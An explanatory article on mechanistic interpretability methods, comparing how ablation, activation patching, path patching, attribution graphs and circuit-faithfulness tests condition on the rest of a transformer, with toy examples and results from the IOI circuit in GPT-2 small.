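# Holding the Rest of the Network Fixed When Interpreting One Component

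## What does it mean to hold the rest of a network fixed?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers alter what one part of a model produces and measure how the model's output changes. The rest of the network has to be in some condition during this test: running as usual, running on a different input, held at average values, or retrained without the part. The measured effect depends on both the part and the condition, so the same part can be irrelevant under one condition and essential under another.

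### The residual stream and its components

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head at the last word can copy information from a name ten words earlier. A head's "attention" is the set of weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier position. MLPs process each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

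This architecture is convenient to take apart because of how its modules connect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that the field still uses. Every position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each module reads its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a module adds stays in the sum unless a later module adds something that cancels it. The paper also points out that the heads of one layer, which textbooks usually describe as a single joint operation, are mathematically equivalent to separate heads that each add their own vector to the sum.

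Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum out in full. Leaving normalization aside, at the last layer it is

final stream = token embedding + attention output of layer 1 + MLP output of layer 1 + … + attention output of the last layer + MLP output of the last layer.

The model then multiplies the final stream by a matrix (the unembedding) to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Since multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the sum of the products, each token's logit is almost exactly a sum of contributions, one from each module. The sum is not exact because a normalization step just before the multiplication divides the stream by a measure of its size. Every module affects that size, and so affects the scale of every other module's contribution.

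*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines a component as anything that adds its output to the residual stream. This includes an attention layer, a single head, an MLP layer, a neuron inside it and, for simplicity, the embedding. Many researchers also use the word for a direction in activation space because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a direction spread over many neurons may track one concept better. A component in this broad sense includes the weights that produce it, and "the rest" is everything else in the network.

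Each term in the sum depends on the terms before it. The MLP of layer 8, for example, computes its output from what the first seven layers and its own layer's attention heads have added to the stream, so removing one term can change many of the later ones. The sum correctly describes one run of the model, but it does not show what would happen if a component were removed.

### Why researchers change one component at a time

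Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought a method from causal statistics to the individual neurons and attention heads of pre-trained transformers. Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause among the routes by which it reaches an outcome. They studied gender bias and treated the neurons and heads as the routes. Changing one component at a time has since become routine. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the exploratory stage of a typical project as a sweep in which the researcher changes one component, notes the output, restores the component and moves on to the next. The researcher changes many components at once only later, to confirm a hypothesis.

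Part of the reason is the number of interventions required. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this literature uses, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Testing them one at a time takes 144 interventions, testing every pair takes 10,296, and testing every subset would take about 2 × 10⁴³. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) remarks that searching over combinations of heads, guided by prior guesses about what they do, does not scale and is no longer standard practice.

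The other reason is the logic of a controlled experiment. If only one thing changes and the output changes too, the first change must have caused the second. People often also infer that the component would have the same effect if the rest of the network were different, but the experiment gives no evidence for that.

### Activations pinned, weights frozen, or weights free to retrain

Three different experiments can all be taken as tests of what one component does, and a tiny model shows how much their results can differ. Suppose component A adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. Component B, in a later layer, reads A's output and adds half that amount, 1, so the logit is 3. Now suppose we remove A.

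In the strictest version, every later component keeps the output it gave before. B still adds its 1, as if A were present, and the logit falls from 3 to 1. The loss of 2 is A's **direct effect**. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally: the component is set to its new value, all other variables are reset to the values they would have had in the original context, and the outputs are compared. In a transformer, one can compute this without a second run by multiplying the vector that the component added to the stream by the unembedding matrix, as Rushing and Nanda do. The normalization factor must also stay at its original value, because otherwise the contributions would no longer be additive. A component that only supplies information to later components can have a direct effect of zero. So can any component at an earlier position in the text, because only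 components at the final position write into the stream that the model uses to predict the next token.

In the second version, only the weights stay frozen, so the later components recompute their outputs from the changed stream. B now reads nothing and adds nothing, the logit falls to 0, and the loss is 3. McGrath and colleagues call this the **total effect**, since the change can cascade through all later layers. Most interpretability papers report this effect when they ablate a component, that is, replace its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or an average. If B instead added more when A's output was removed, a response called self-repair, the total effect would be smaller than the direct one.

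The third version lets the weights change too. The researcher removes A permanently and trains the remaining weights, either from their current values or from scratch. B may then learn to do some or all of A's work. The final loss depends on what the reduced network can learn, which the researcher can't determine from the trained model's current behavior. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, notes that "ablation" is used in two senses. In interpretability papers, it means deleting a part from a trained network and running the network again, but in the tables of papers that propose new architectures, it often means training a network that never had the part. Tian usefully calls the second "retraining".

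| Experiment | What stays as it was | What may change | Loss when A goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | All weights and all other outputs | A's output only | 2 |
| Total effect | All weights | A's output and everything computed from it | 3 |
| Retraining | The architecture, apart from A | The remaining weights as well | Depends on what the rest learns |

The right experiment depends on the question. The direct effect shows what a head contributed to the output on a particular prompt. The total effect shows what a deployed model would do if the head failed, because no one retrains a deployed model between one token and the next. The retraining experiment helps a designer decide whether the head is worth building. Errors arise when people use the result of one experiment to answer a question that calls for another.

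### Conditional and marginal effects

Freezing the weights does not specify how the rest of the network runs during the test. In the simplest case, the rest is left intact, and the model runs on its normal input with only the one component changed.

The rest of the network can also be corrupted, which means it runs on an altered input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher can run the Colosseum prompt, insert one component's activation from the Louvre run, and see whether "Rome" becomes less likely. Or they can run the Louvre prompt, insert the same component's activation from the Colosseum run, and see whether "Rome" becomes more likely. Both experiments compare the same two activations of the same component, but the rest of the network runs on a different prompt in each. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results can differ a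 great deal.

A third possibility is to replace the output of each surrounding component with its average over many inputs. Researchers do this to see whether a small group of components can produce a behavior on its own.

There are also mixed cases, in which the rest of the network is intact except for one chosen group of units. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses δz_u for the change in the logits from removing unit *u* while a set *S* of other units is present, and δz_{u|S} for the change from removing *u* after *S* has been removed. The vertical bar means "given", as in conditional probability.

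All of these fit one definition. Let *Y*(*c*, *s*) be the model's output when the component has value *c* and the rest is in condition *s*. The **conditional effect** of changing the component from *c* to *c*′ is

*E*(*s*) = *Y*(*c*, *s*) − *Y*(*c*′, *s*),

with *s* held at one stated condition. The **marginal effect** is the average of *E*(*s*) over a stated distribution of conditions. If *E*(*s*) is the same for every *s*, the two coincide, and one can speak of "the effect" of a component without further qualification. If *E*(*s*) varies, there are as many conditional effects as there are conditions, and as many marginal effects as there are ways to weight them. An average in which the rest is intact half the time and corrupted half the time will in general differ from an average over every possible subset of missing components. A marginal effect without its distribution is therefore not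 a definite quantity.

If the rest of the network is intact on every prompt, an effect averaged over those prompts is still conditional on the rest being intact. Most published effects are means over hundreds or thousands of prompts, which can make them look like marginal effects.

The economic term "marginal contribution" can be confusing here because it refers to a conditional effect in the sense just defined. It means what a player adds by joining an existing group, with that group held fixed. Some interpretability papers use the term the same way. For example, Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe a head's marginal contribution as shrinking when the rest of the circuit runs on the clean input. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages such contributions over every order in which the players could join, which gives a marginal effect.

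### A worked example

The difference appears even with only two components, *a* and *b*. Let both equal 1, and let removing a component set it to 0. Suppose the output is the larger of the two, max(*a*, *b*); their product, *a* × *b*; or their average, (*a* + *b*)/2. With both components in place, the output is 1 in all three cases.

| | max(*a*, *b*) | *a* × *b* | (*a* + *b*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
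| Cost of removing *a* while *b* is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Cost of removing *a* when *b* is already 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of removing *a*, averaged over both orders of removal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The top row shows the effect of removing one component at a time from the intact model. Under the maximum, *a* looks useless because *b* supplies the same value. Under the product, *a* looks responsible for the whole output, and by symmetry so does *b*. The drops in output from the two single removals add up to 0 for the maximum and 2 for the product, although removing both components lowers the output by exactly 1 in each case. The single drops add up to the joint drop only for the average.

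The second row reverses the results of the first. With *b* removed, *a* determines the whole output under the maximum and has no effect under the product. Both rows are correct, because each gives the effect of *a* under a different condition.

The last row averages the loss from removing *a* over the two orders in which the pair can be removed. The top row gives the loss when *a* is removed first, with *b* still present, and the row below it gives the loss when *a* is removed second. The mean is 1/2 in every column. This seems a fair way to divide credit, since the components are interchangeable and share a total of 1. But it describes the mechanism poorly, because it no longer distinguishes a pair of duplicates from a pair in which each part is indispensable.

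The average distinguishes two cases that look the same in the top row. If the output were simply *b*, *a* would play no part, and removing it from the intact system would have no effect, just as under the maximum. But the average effect of removing *a* would also be 0, whereas under the maximum it is 1/2. Finding no effect in the intact system can therefore mean either that a component does nothing or that something else does the same job, and repeating the same test can't show which.

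Retraining gives another answer. If *a* is permanently removed, further training might replace the product *a* × *b* with *b* alone, which would reduce a loss of 1 to 0.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections inside a model into OR, AND and ADDER gates, which closely resemble these toy functions. In an OR gate either input is enough, as with the maximum. In an AND gate the output needs every input, as with the product. In an ADDER gate each input contributes its own share. Real activations vary continuously and seldom fit a gate exactly, so Chen and colleagues allow that removing one input of an OR gate may cause a negligible change, whereas an ideal gate would show none. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that in a transformer, a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves something like an AND, and parallel heads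 with redundant jobs behave something like an OR.

### The IOI task and its circuit

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences of this kind, generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Its main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. The difference is positive when the model gives the correct name the higher logit.

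A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together carry out something close to this procedure. Such a set of components, with the connections between them, is called a circuit. A head's label usually gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 (or L9H6) is head 6 of layer 9.

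The circuit ends with three *name movers*, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. At the final position of the sentence, they attend to the earlier names and copy the name they attend to into the output, which raises that name's logit. They favor Mary over John mainly because of four *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject). These attend to the second "John" and write a signal into the residual stream that shifts the name movers' attention away from both occurrences of that name. The S-inhibition heads rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first, and induction heads obtain similar information with the help of previous token heads.

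The *negative name movers*, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names much as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so reduces the training loss when it is wrong. The eight *backup name movers* do not normally move the name to the output, but they start doing so when the ordinary name movers are missing.

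A backup name mover can't be identified from the intact model alone, because the label depends on how a head behaves after other heads have been removed. The backups and the name movers are loosely comparable to *a* and *b* in the maximum. The name movers and the S-inhibition heads are more like *a* and *b* in the product, again loosely, since copying a name is of little use without a signal about which name to avoid, and that signal has no effect without a head to act on it.

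The circuit as a whole is conditional too. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and left the MLPs, normalization layers and embeddings working normally, so their 26-head circuit explains how the heads do the task given that the other components keep running. This choice also affects what they mean by "direct". When they measured a head's direct effect on the logits, they held the other heads to their original outputs but let the head's influence pass through later MLPs, which McGrath and colleagues' definition would have held fixed.

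## What do ablation and activation patching hold fixed?

An ablation and an activation patch are the same operation with different replacement values. The model runs on a prompt, and the researcher replaces the chosen component's output with another vector. As Li and Janson (2024) describe in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, everything before the component computes its usual output, the component takes the new value, and every later part recomputes from what it now receives. The weights never change. Unless the researcher intervenes further, the result is the replacement's total effect, conditional on the prompt the model is running on.

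| Procedure | State of the rest | Value given to the component | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Running on the normal prompt | Zero, an average, a value from a random prompt, or the least harmful constant | What the output loses without the component's information about the prompt |
| Noising patch | Running on the clean prompt | Its value on the corrupted prompt | Whether the clean value is necessary while the rest is clean |
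| Denoising patch | Running on the corrupted prompt | Its value on the clean prompt | Whether the clean value is sufficient while the rest is corrupted |
| Path patch | Clean, with the other attention heads pinned | Its corrupted value, passed only to chosen receivers | What the component supplies to those receivers directly |
| Attribution patch | Running on the clean prompt | None; a gradient predicts the effect | Roughly what a noising patch would show |
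| Circuit faithfulness test | Everything outside the circuit at average or corrupted values | The circuit's components run normally | Whether the circuit can produce the behavior without the rest |
| Attribution graph | Attention patterns and normalization pinned | None; the links are linear and can be read off | How strongly one feature pushes on another on one prompt |

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

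Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It needs no second prompt, but zero is not a neutral value. A head may write nearly the same vector on every prompt, with small variations that carry its information. Later components were trained with that constant vector in the residual stream, and zero ablation removes it along with the variations. Wang and colleagues suggested that later parts of the network may rely on the average as an implicit bias term, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy.

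Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what all the prompts share, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. In every IOI prompt some name occurs twice, and averaging over such prompts would preserve the information that a name repeats, which helps the model do the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each sentence template, so their ablation removes the names and the repetition but keeps the grammatical role of every position.

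An average activation can also preserve the information that ablation is meant to remove. If only one prompt in the dataset has a token at some late position, the average at that position is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson therefore pool the late positions.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt, drawn at random, so the new value is realistic but doesn't match the current prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) considers mean and resample ablation more principled than zero ablation because they keep the model closer to its usual activations. Both methods preserve whatever is constant across the prompts, so a component that does the same grammatical work on every sentence in the set will look unimportant. This is useful for isolating a narrow task, but it misleads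 anyone who wants to know whether the model could do without the component.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm that a replacement value can do. In *deletion*, later components lose information about the prompt, and only this harm measures what the replaced component contributed. In *spoofing*, the new value gives later components false information. It may make the prompt look like a different prompt, or it may conflict with other components' outputs and so produce a combination that later components did not receive in training.

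They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, *x* and *x*′, and relies entirely on one component to distinguish them. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information were simply removed, a sensible output would be 50% for each label. The loss, measured as KL divergence (how far one probability distribution departs from another), would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value for *x*′ while the model runs on *x*, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the information about *x*, but the second also passes later components false information that the input is *x*′.

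Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage. Write *M*(*x*) for the model's normal output and *M*(*x*; *a*) for its output when the component is set to *a*. The replacement is

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimizes the average of KL(*M*(*x*) ‖ *M*(*x*; *a*)) over the prompts *x* of the task.

There is no formula for the constant *a*\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent. They train only this constant and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

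This gives a lower bound because zero, mean and resample ablation all write a value independent of the current prompt. The expected loss of any such method is an average of the losses from individual constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Since *a*\* also contains no information about the prompt, any loss beyond what *a*\* produces must come from spoofing.

The excess turns out to be most of the loss. Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task:

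| Replacement value | Average loss over all components | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Same sentence with other names | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, the excess is about 89% of the loss from zero ablation, 82% from resample ablation and 67% from mean ablation. The excess differs between components, so it also changes their ranking. The matched sentences change only the names, so they can introduce little conflicting information. The rank correlation with the ranking they produce is 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

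Li and Janson acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. A component that always carries strong, specific information may have no neutral value. The search for a harmless constant may also find one that activates a mechanism the model was not using for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because redundancy would waste capacity, but the eight backup name movers in the IOI circuit are a reason to doubt this. A low optimal loss therefore shows that the model *can* do the task without the component's information, but not how it does the task with that information.

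### Unnatural activations

Researchers often describe the problem with replacement values as being out-of-distribution, meaning that they put the network into an internal state that never occurs in normal use. The network's behavior in that state may reveal little about its normal operation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), describes zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction and recommends it only when no contrasting pair of inputs is available. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence, from models of up to 6 billion parameters, that some ways of corrupting a prompt cause abnormal behavior.

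Li and Janson find this criterion too blunt. A neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of values that the model would never produce. Many such combinations are harmless because later components respond to the new value just as they would have to the old one. An ordinary-looking value can also mislead, as in the two-input classifier, where the written value is exactly what the component produces on *x*′.

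Retraining the network with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, could make zero a fair replacement value, because the network would learn to treat zero as "no information". But the researcher would then be studying a different network. Dropout also favors spreading each function across many components, which makes behavior harder to localize.

### Noising and denoising

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a second prompt, as in the Colosseum and Louvre example. A noising patch writes a component's corrupted value into a run on the clean prompt to measure how much of the clean behavior disappears. A denoising patch writes the clean value into a run on the corrupted prompt to measure how much of that behavior returns.

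The choice of prompts also determines what the experiment can find, since a component that behaves identically on both prompts will show no effect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from an Italian version of the phrase locates the parts that represent the language, while activations from "The Louvre is in" locate the parts that handle the landmark. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that depend on which leader is named, but misses any that establish that the answer should be a country.

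People commonly say that noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising whether it is sufficient, but both words can mislead, as another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples shows. In an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer takes input from both words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the word embeddings are all necessary, while denoising picks out only the neuron. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron alone succeeds because its saved value was computed from the clean head and embeddings. The neuron is therefore sufficient only in the sense that its clean output is enough, since it could not have computed that output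 from a corrupted prompt.

When components are redundant, as *a* and *b* are under the maximum, denoising either one may, by contrast, restore the output, even though noising either one may hardly change it. In general, the results of the two procedures differ by an interaction term, which reflects how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

That state depends on both the prompt and the method of corruption. In causal tracing, an early form of denoising, the researcher corrupts a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject. Li and Janson compared this with replacing those embeddings by an optimal constant, in the larger model GPT-2 XL. They restored the clean outputs of five consecutive attention layers at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%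 of the lost probability of the right answer, while no group of five recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centered on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Both cases used restored activations from the same clean runs, so the difference is due entirely to the corrupted state of the rest of the network.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch reaches every later component that reads the changed stream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to chosen receivers. It takes three steps:

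1. Run the clean and the corrupted prompt and save the activations of all heads.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sending head at its corrupted value and every other head pinned at its clean value. Let the MLPs recompute, and record what now reaches the receivers.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receivers the recorded input, and let everything after them recompute.

The result resembles a direct effect between sender and receiver, since no other head may respond, and is a total effect after the receiver. Wang and colleagues worked backward through the IOI circuit this way. They first used the logits as the receiver and found the name movers, whose corruption lowered the logit difference, and the negative name movers, whose corruption raised it. They then used the name movers' queries (the part of a head's input that helps select which tokens it attends to) as receivers and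 found the four S-inhibition heads.

Path patching can distinguish structures that look the same under ordinary patching. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such structures. In the first, component A affects the output C only through component B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B reads from A and amplifies or cancels the signal. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to C has an effect only in the second. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes path patching into a formalism for stating and testing claims about where a behavior is located. The method is hard to scale because the number of complete paths through a transformer grows exponentially with its depth.

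### Gradient estimates

Even single connections are numerous. Li and Janson count 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small, and an exact patch needs a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. In the form that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives for a component *c*, the score is

(*a*_corrupted − *a*_clean) · ∂*L*/∂*a*, with the gradient taken at the clean activation,

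where *a* is the component's activation and *L* is the output measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The first factor is the change that a noising patch would make. The second is the rate at which the output would begin to respond. According to *SAGE* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every connection in the model.

Attribution patching keeps the whole network in its clean state, including the component itself, and assumes that the output changes linearly as the component moves to its corrupted value. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared its scores with exact patches and found a weak relationship (*R*² = 0.27). The estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. In the outliers the paper examined, the real response flattened out before the component reached its corrupted value. The paper still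 found that attribution patching could beat slower patching methods at recovering circuits, so it may be better for filtering candidates than for measuring any one effect.

The linear approximation fails completely where the output measure is locally flat. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the example of measuring the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero and every component gets a score of zero. The paper proposes using integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of steps between the clean and corrupted states.

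This changes what stays fixed. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version in which the steps blend the embeddings of the two prompts, so the entire network moves toward its corrupted state and the score no longer reflects the clean condition alone. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a version closer to a noising patch, which sets the activation itself to each intermediate value and recomputes the output measure.

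### Testing a circuit with the rest replaced

A faithfulness test lets a proposed circuit run and replaces everything else, which reverses the usual arrangement. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues set the attention heads outside it to their means over the three-name prompts. They score the circuit by the remaining logit difference, as a percentage of the full model's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that when the replacement values come from a corrupted prompt, this test is a noising patch on all components outside the circuit at once.

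The test is therefore as conditional as a test of one component. Miller and colleagues list six choices the experimenter must make: the size of the units, whether to replace whole outputs or single connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same set of choices.

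Some of these differences matter more than they appear to. To test whether a circuit can reproduce the model's behavior, a researcher can run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean values, or run the clean prompt and corrupt every connection outside the circuit. In the first test, the components outside the circuit still recompute, so clean information can leave the circuit, pass through them and help produce the answer. In the second, clean information can travel only through the circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the method as well as the circuit, and that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

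Li and Janson's results support this. They searched for circuits of 1,000 connections on the IOI task under several replacement rules. When they replaced values outside the circuit with optimal constants, the loss was 32% lower than with values from matched sentences, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. The rule also changes how good the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified by hand looks, even though its components stay the same. Under optimal ablation, it looks nearly as good as possible, since the best automatically found circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. It looks poor under the other rules, where circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower.

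### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead freezes each head's attention pattern and the normalization scale factors at their values on the chosen prompt. It also replaces the language model's MLPs with a trained substitute built from many features, few of which are active at once, and adds correction terms so that the output on that prompt matches the original. With the attention patterns and scale factors frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the token embeddings and the correction terms. The attribution graph shows each contribution as a weighted link.

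The links describe direct influence on one prompt, given where the heads attended, but do not explain why they attended there. Such a graph would omit an influence like that of the S-inhibition heads, which act by shifting the name movers' attention. The linearity also holds only while the frozen parts stay frozen, so Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model and observing the response.

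### A patch measures a contrast and an ablation measures a level

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that patching and ablation can disagree about whether a component matters even when no other component compensates for its loss. Compensation is a natural explanation when a patch suggests that the component matters and an ablation suggests that it does not, but it is not the only possible one.

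The proof uses a model in which every component's contribution simply adds to the output. Let the score on input *x* be

*s*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + *w*₁(*x*) + *w*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ(*x*),

where *w*ᵢ(*x*) is what component *i* contributes and *u*(*x*) is everything else. The model's decision is the sign of *s*. Take a receiving input *B*, on which the score is negative, and a donor input *A*, on which it is positive.

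Patching component *i* from *A* into *B* replaces *w*ᵢ(*B*) with *w*ᵢ(*A*), so the score changes by *w*ᵢ(*A*) − *w*ᵢ(*B*), the component's *contrast* between the inputs. Deleting the component on *B* replaces *w*ᵢ(*B*) with zero, so the score changes by −*w*ᵢ(*B*), the negative of the component's *level* on *B*. The contrast also depends on *w*ᵢ(*A*), so neither quantity bounds the other.

Suppose a network's score adds the values of two components, which are (−1, −1) on the receiving input and (2, 2) on the donor, so the scores are −2 and 4. Patching one component gives 2 − 1 = 1, which flips the decision. Deleting one gives 0 − 1 = −1, which does not. Each component is therefore sufficient under patching but not necessary under ablation. The other component stays at −1 in both cases, so no repair has taken place. Khemais constructs such cases for any number of components from two upward.

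Patching and deletion can also disagree in the opposite way. If the values are (−3, 1) on the receiving input and (−3, 5) on the donor, the scores are −2 and 2. Patching the first component changes nothing because its value is the same on both inputs, but deleting it raises the receiving input's score to 1 and flips the decision.

Khemais describes the contrast as one between altering a single run and altering the weights behind every run. But Khemais also proves that, for one component on one input, editing the component's output weights has the same effect throughout the network as overwriting its activation with the corresponding value. The disagreement must therefore come from the value written in. In the additive model, mean ablation changes the score by the component's average minus its level, just as a patch from an average donor would.

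The additive model simplifies transformers by assuming that removing one component leaves all other contributions unchanged and that the decision is a linear function of the final stream. The first assumption fails in a real transformer, and Khemais derives an exact expression for the resulting error for a head and an MLP in the last layer. Ablating only the MLP gives zero error, but ablating the head generally does not.

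Khemais tested the predictions in small, trained transformers with four layers. Each prompt listed three key–value pairs, then a marker and a displayed token. Under one marker, the token was the key to look up. Under the other, it was a coded form of the key that the network had to translate first. In one network, patching the first-layer MLP alone flipped the answer on 85% of validation pairs. Ablating the weights behind the same MLP left the answer correct on 57% of the receiving prompts. The two measures diverge, but the ablation still did substantial damage, breaking 43% of the answers.

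Khemais ablated 39 combinations of components in five other networks and compared the results with the additive model's predictions. The predictions were right less often when the measured interaction between components was larger (rank correlation −0.83). In the first 14 combinations, the additive model had seemed reliable whenever the interaction was below a clear threshold. Khemais withdrew that claim after finding that nine of the full 39 violated it.

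A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), tests the pretrained language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five IOI examples. For each, Khemais found a circuit of six components by patching and then set all six to zero. The effects of patching and ablation differed by 0.22 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is full recovery of the clean behavior. This confirms that the procedures are not interchangeable in a real model, but it tests the theory only loosely, because the theory compares a patch and an ablation on the same receiving prompt and Khemais patched on one prompt and ablated on the other. Later layers could also respond, so some of the gap may be due to interaction or repair.

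Ablation and patching diverge in a similar way outside language. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data and has three feature-attention heads in each of its 18 layers. On a task where the target was *a* × *b* + *c*, the best patches for head positions 0, 1 and 2 restored similar amounts (0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations). The largest ablation effects were 0.015, 0.016 and 0.076. Position 2 stands out only under ablation, but its largest ablation effect was in layer 0 and its largest patching effect was in layer 6. Those are different heads with separate weights, so the result shows that the two procedures identify different components, not that one component scores high on one test and low on the other.

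## When do the effects of single components fail to add up?

Researchers who measure components one at a time usually then rank them, group them or add up their effects. These steps are safe if each component has the same effect whatever state the others are in. Otherwise, the single effects can sum to more or less than the joint effect, and a ranking made under one condition can reverse under another. This discrepancy is exactly defined, and four runs of the model are enough to compute it.

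### The interaction identity

Vaidyanathan and colleagues start from a clean prompt and a corrupted one. Let *c* and *c*′ be a component's values on the two prompts, and let *s* and *s*′ be the matching states of the rest. Strictly, "the rest" here is whatever reaches the later layers without passing through the component, and the later layers recompute in every run. There are four possible outputs: *Y*(*c*, *s*) from the clean run, *Y*(*c*′, *s*) from a noising patch, *Y*(*c*, *s*′) from a denoising patch and *Y*(*c*′, *s*′) from the corrupted run. The two patching effects are

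noising effect = *Y*(*c*, *s*) − *Y*(*c*′, *s*)

denoising effect = *Y*(*c*, *s*′) − *Y*(*c*′, *s*′)

and the interaction is the difference between them:

interaction = *Y*(*c*, *s*) − *Y*(*c*′, *s*) − *Y*(*c*, *s*′) + *Y*(*c*′, *s*′).

The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. This holds for any network because it is arithmetic on four outputs. The interaction is positive when the component's effect is larger with the rest of the network clean than with it corrupted, and negative when the effect is smaller.

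The toy functions show both signs. Let *a* be the component and *b* the rest, with 1 as the clean value and 0 as the corrupted value:

| | max(*a*, *b*) | *a* × *b* | (*a* + *b*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only *a* corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only *b* corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect of *a* | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Denoising effect of *a* | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
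| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

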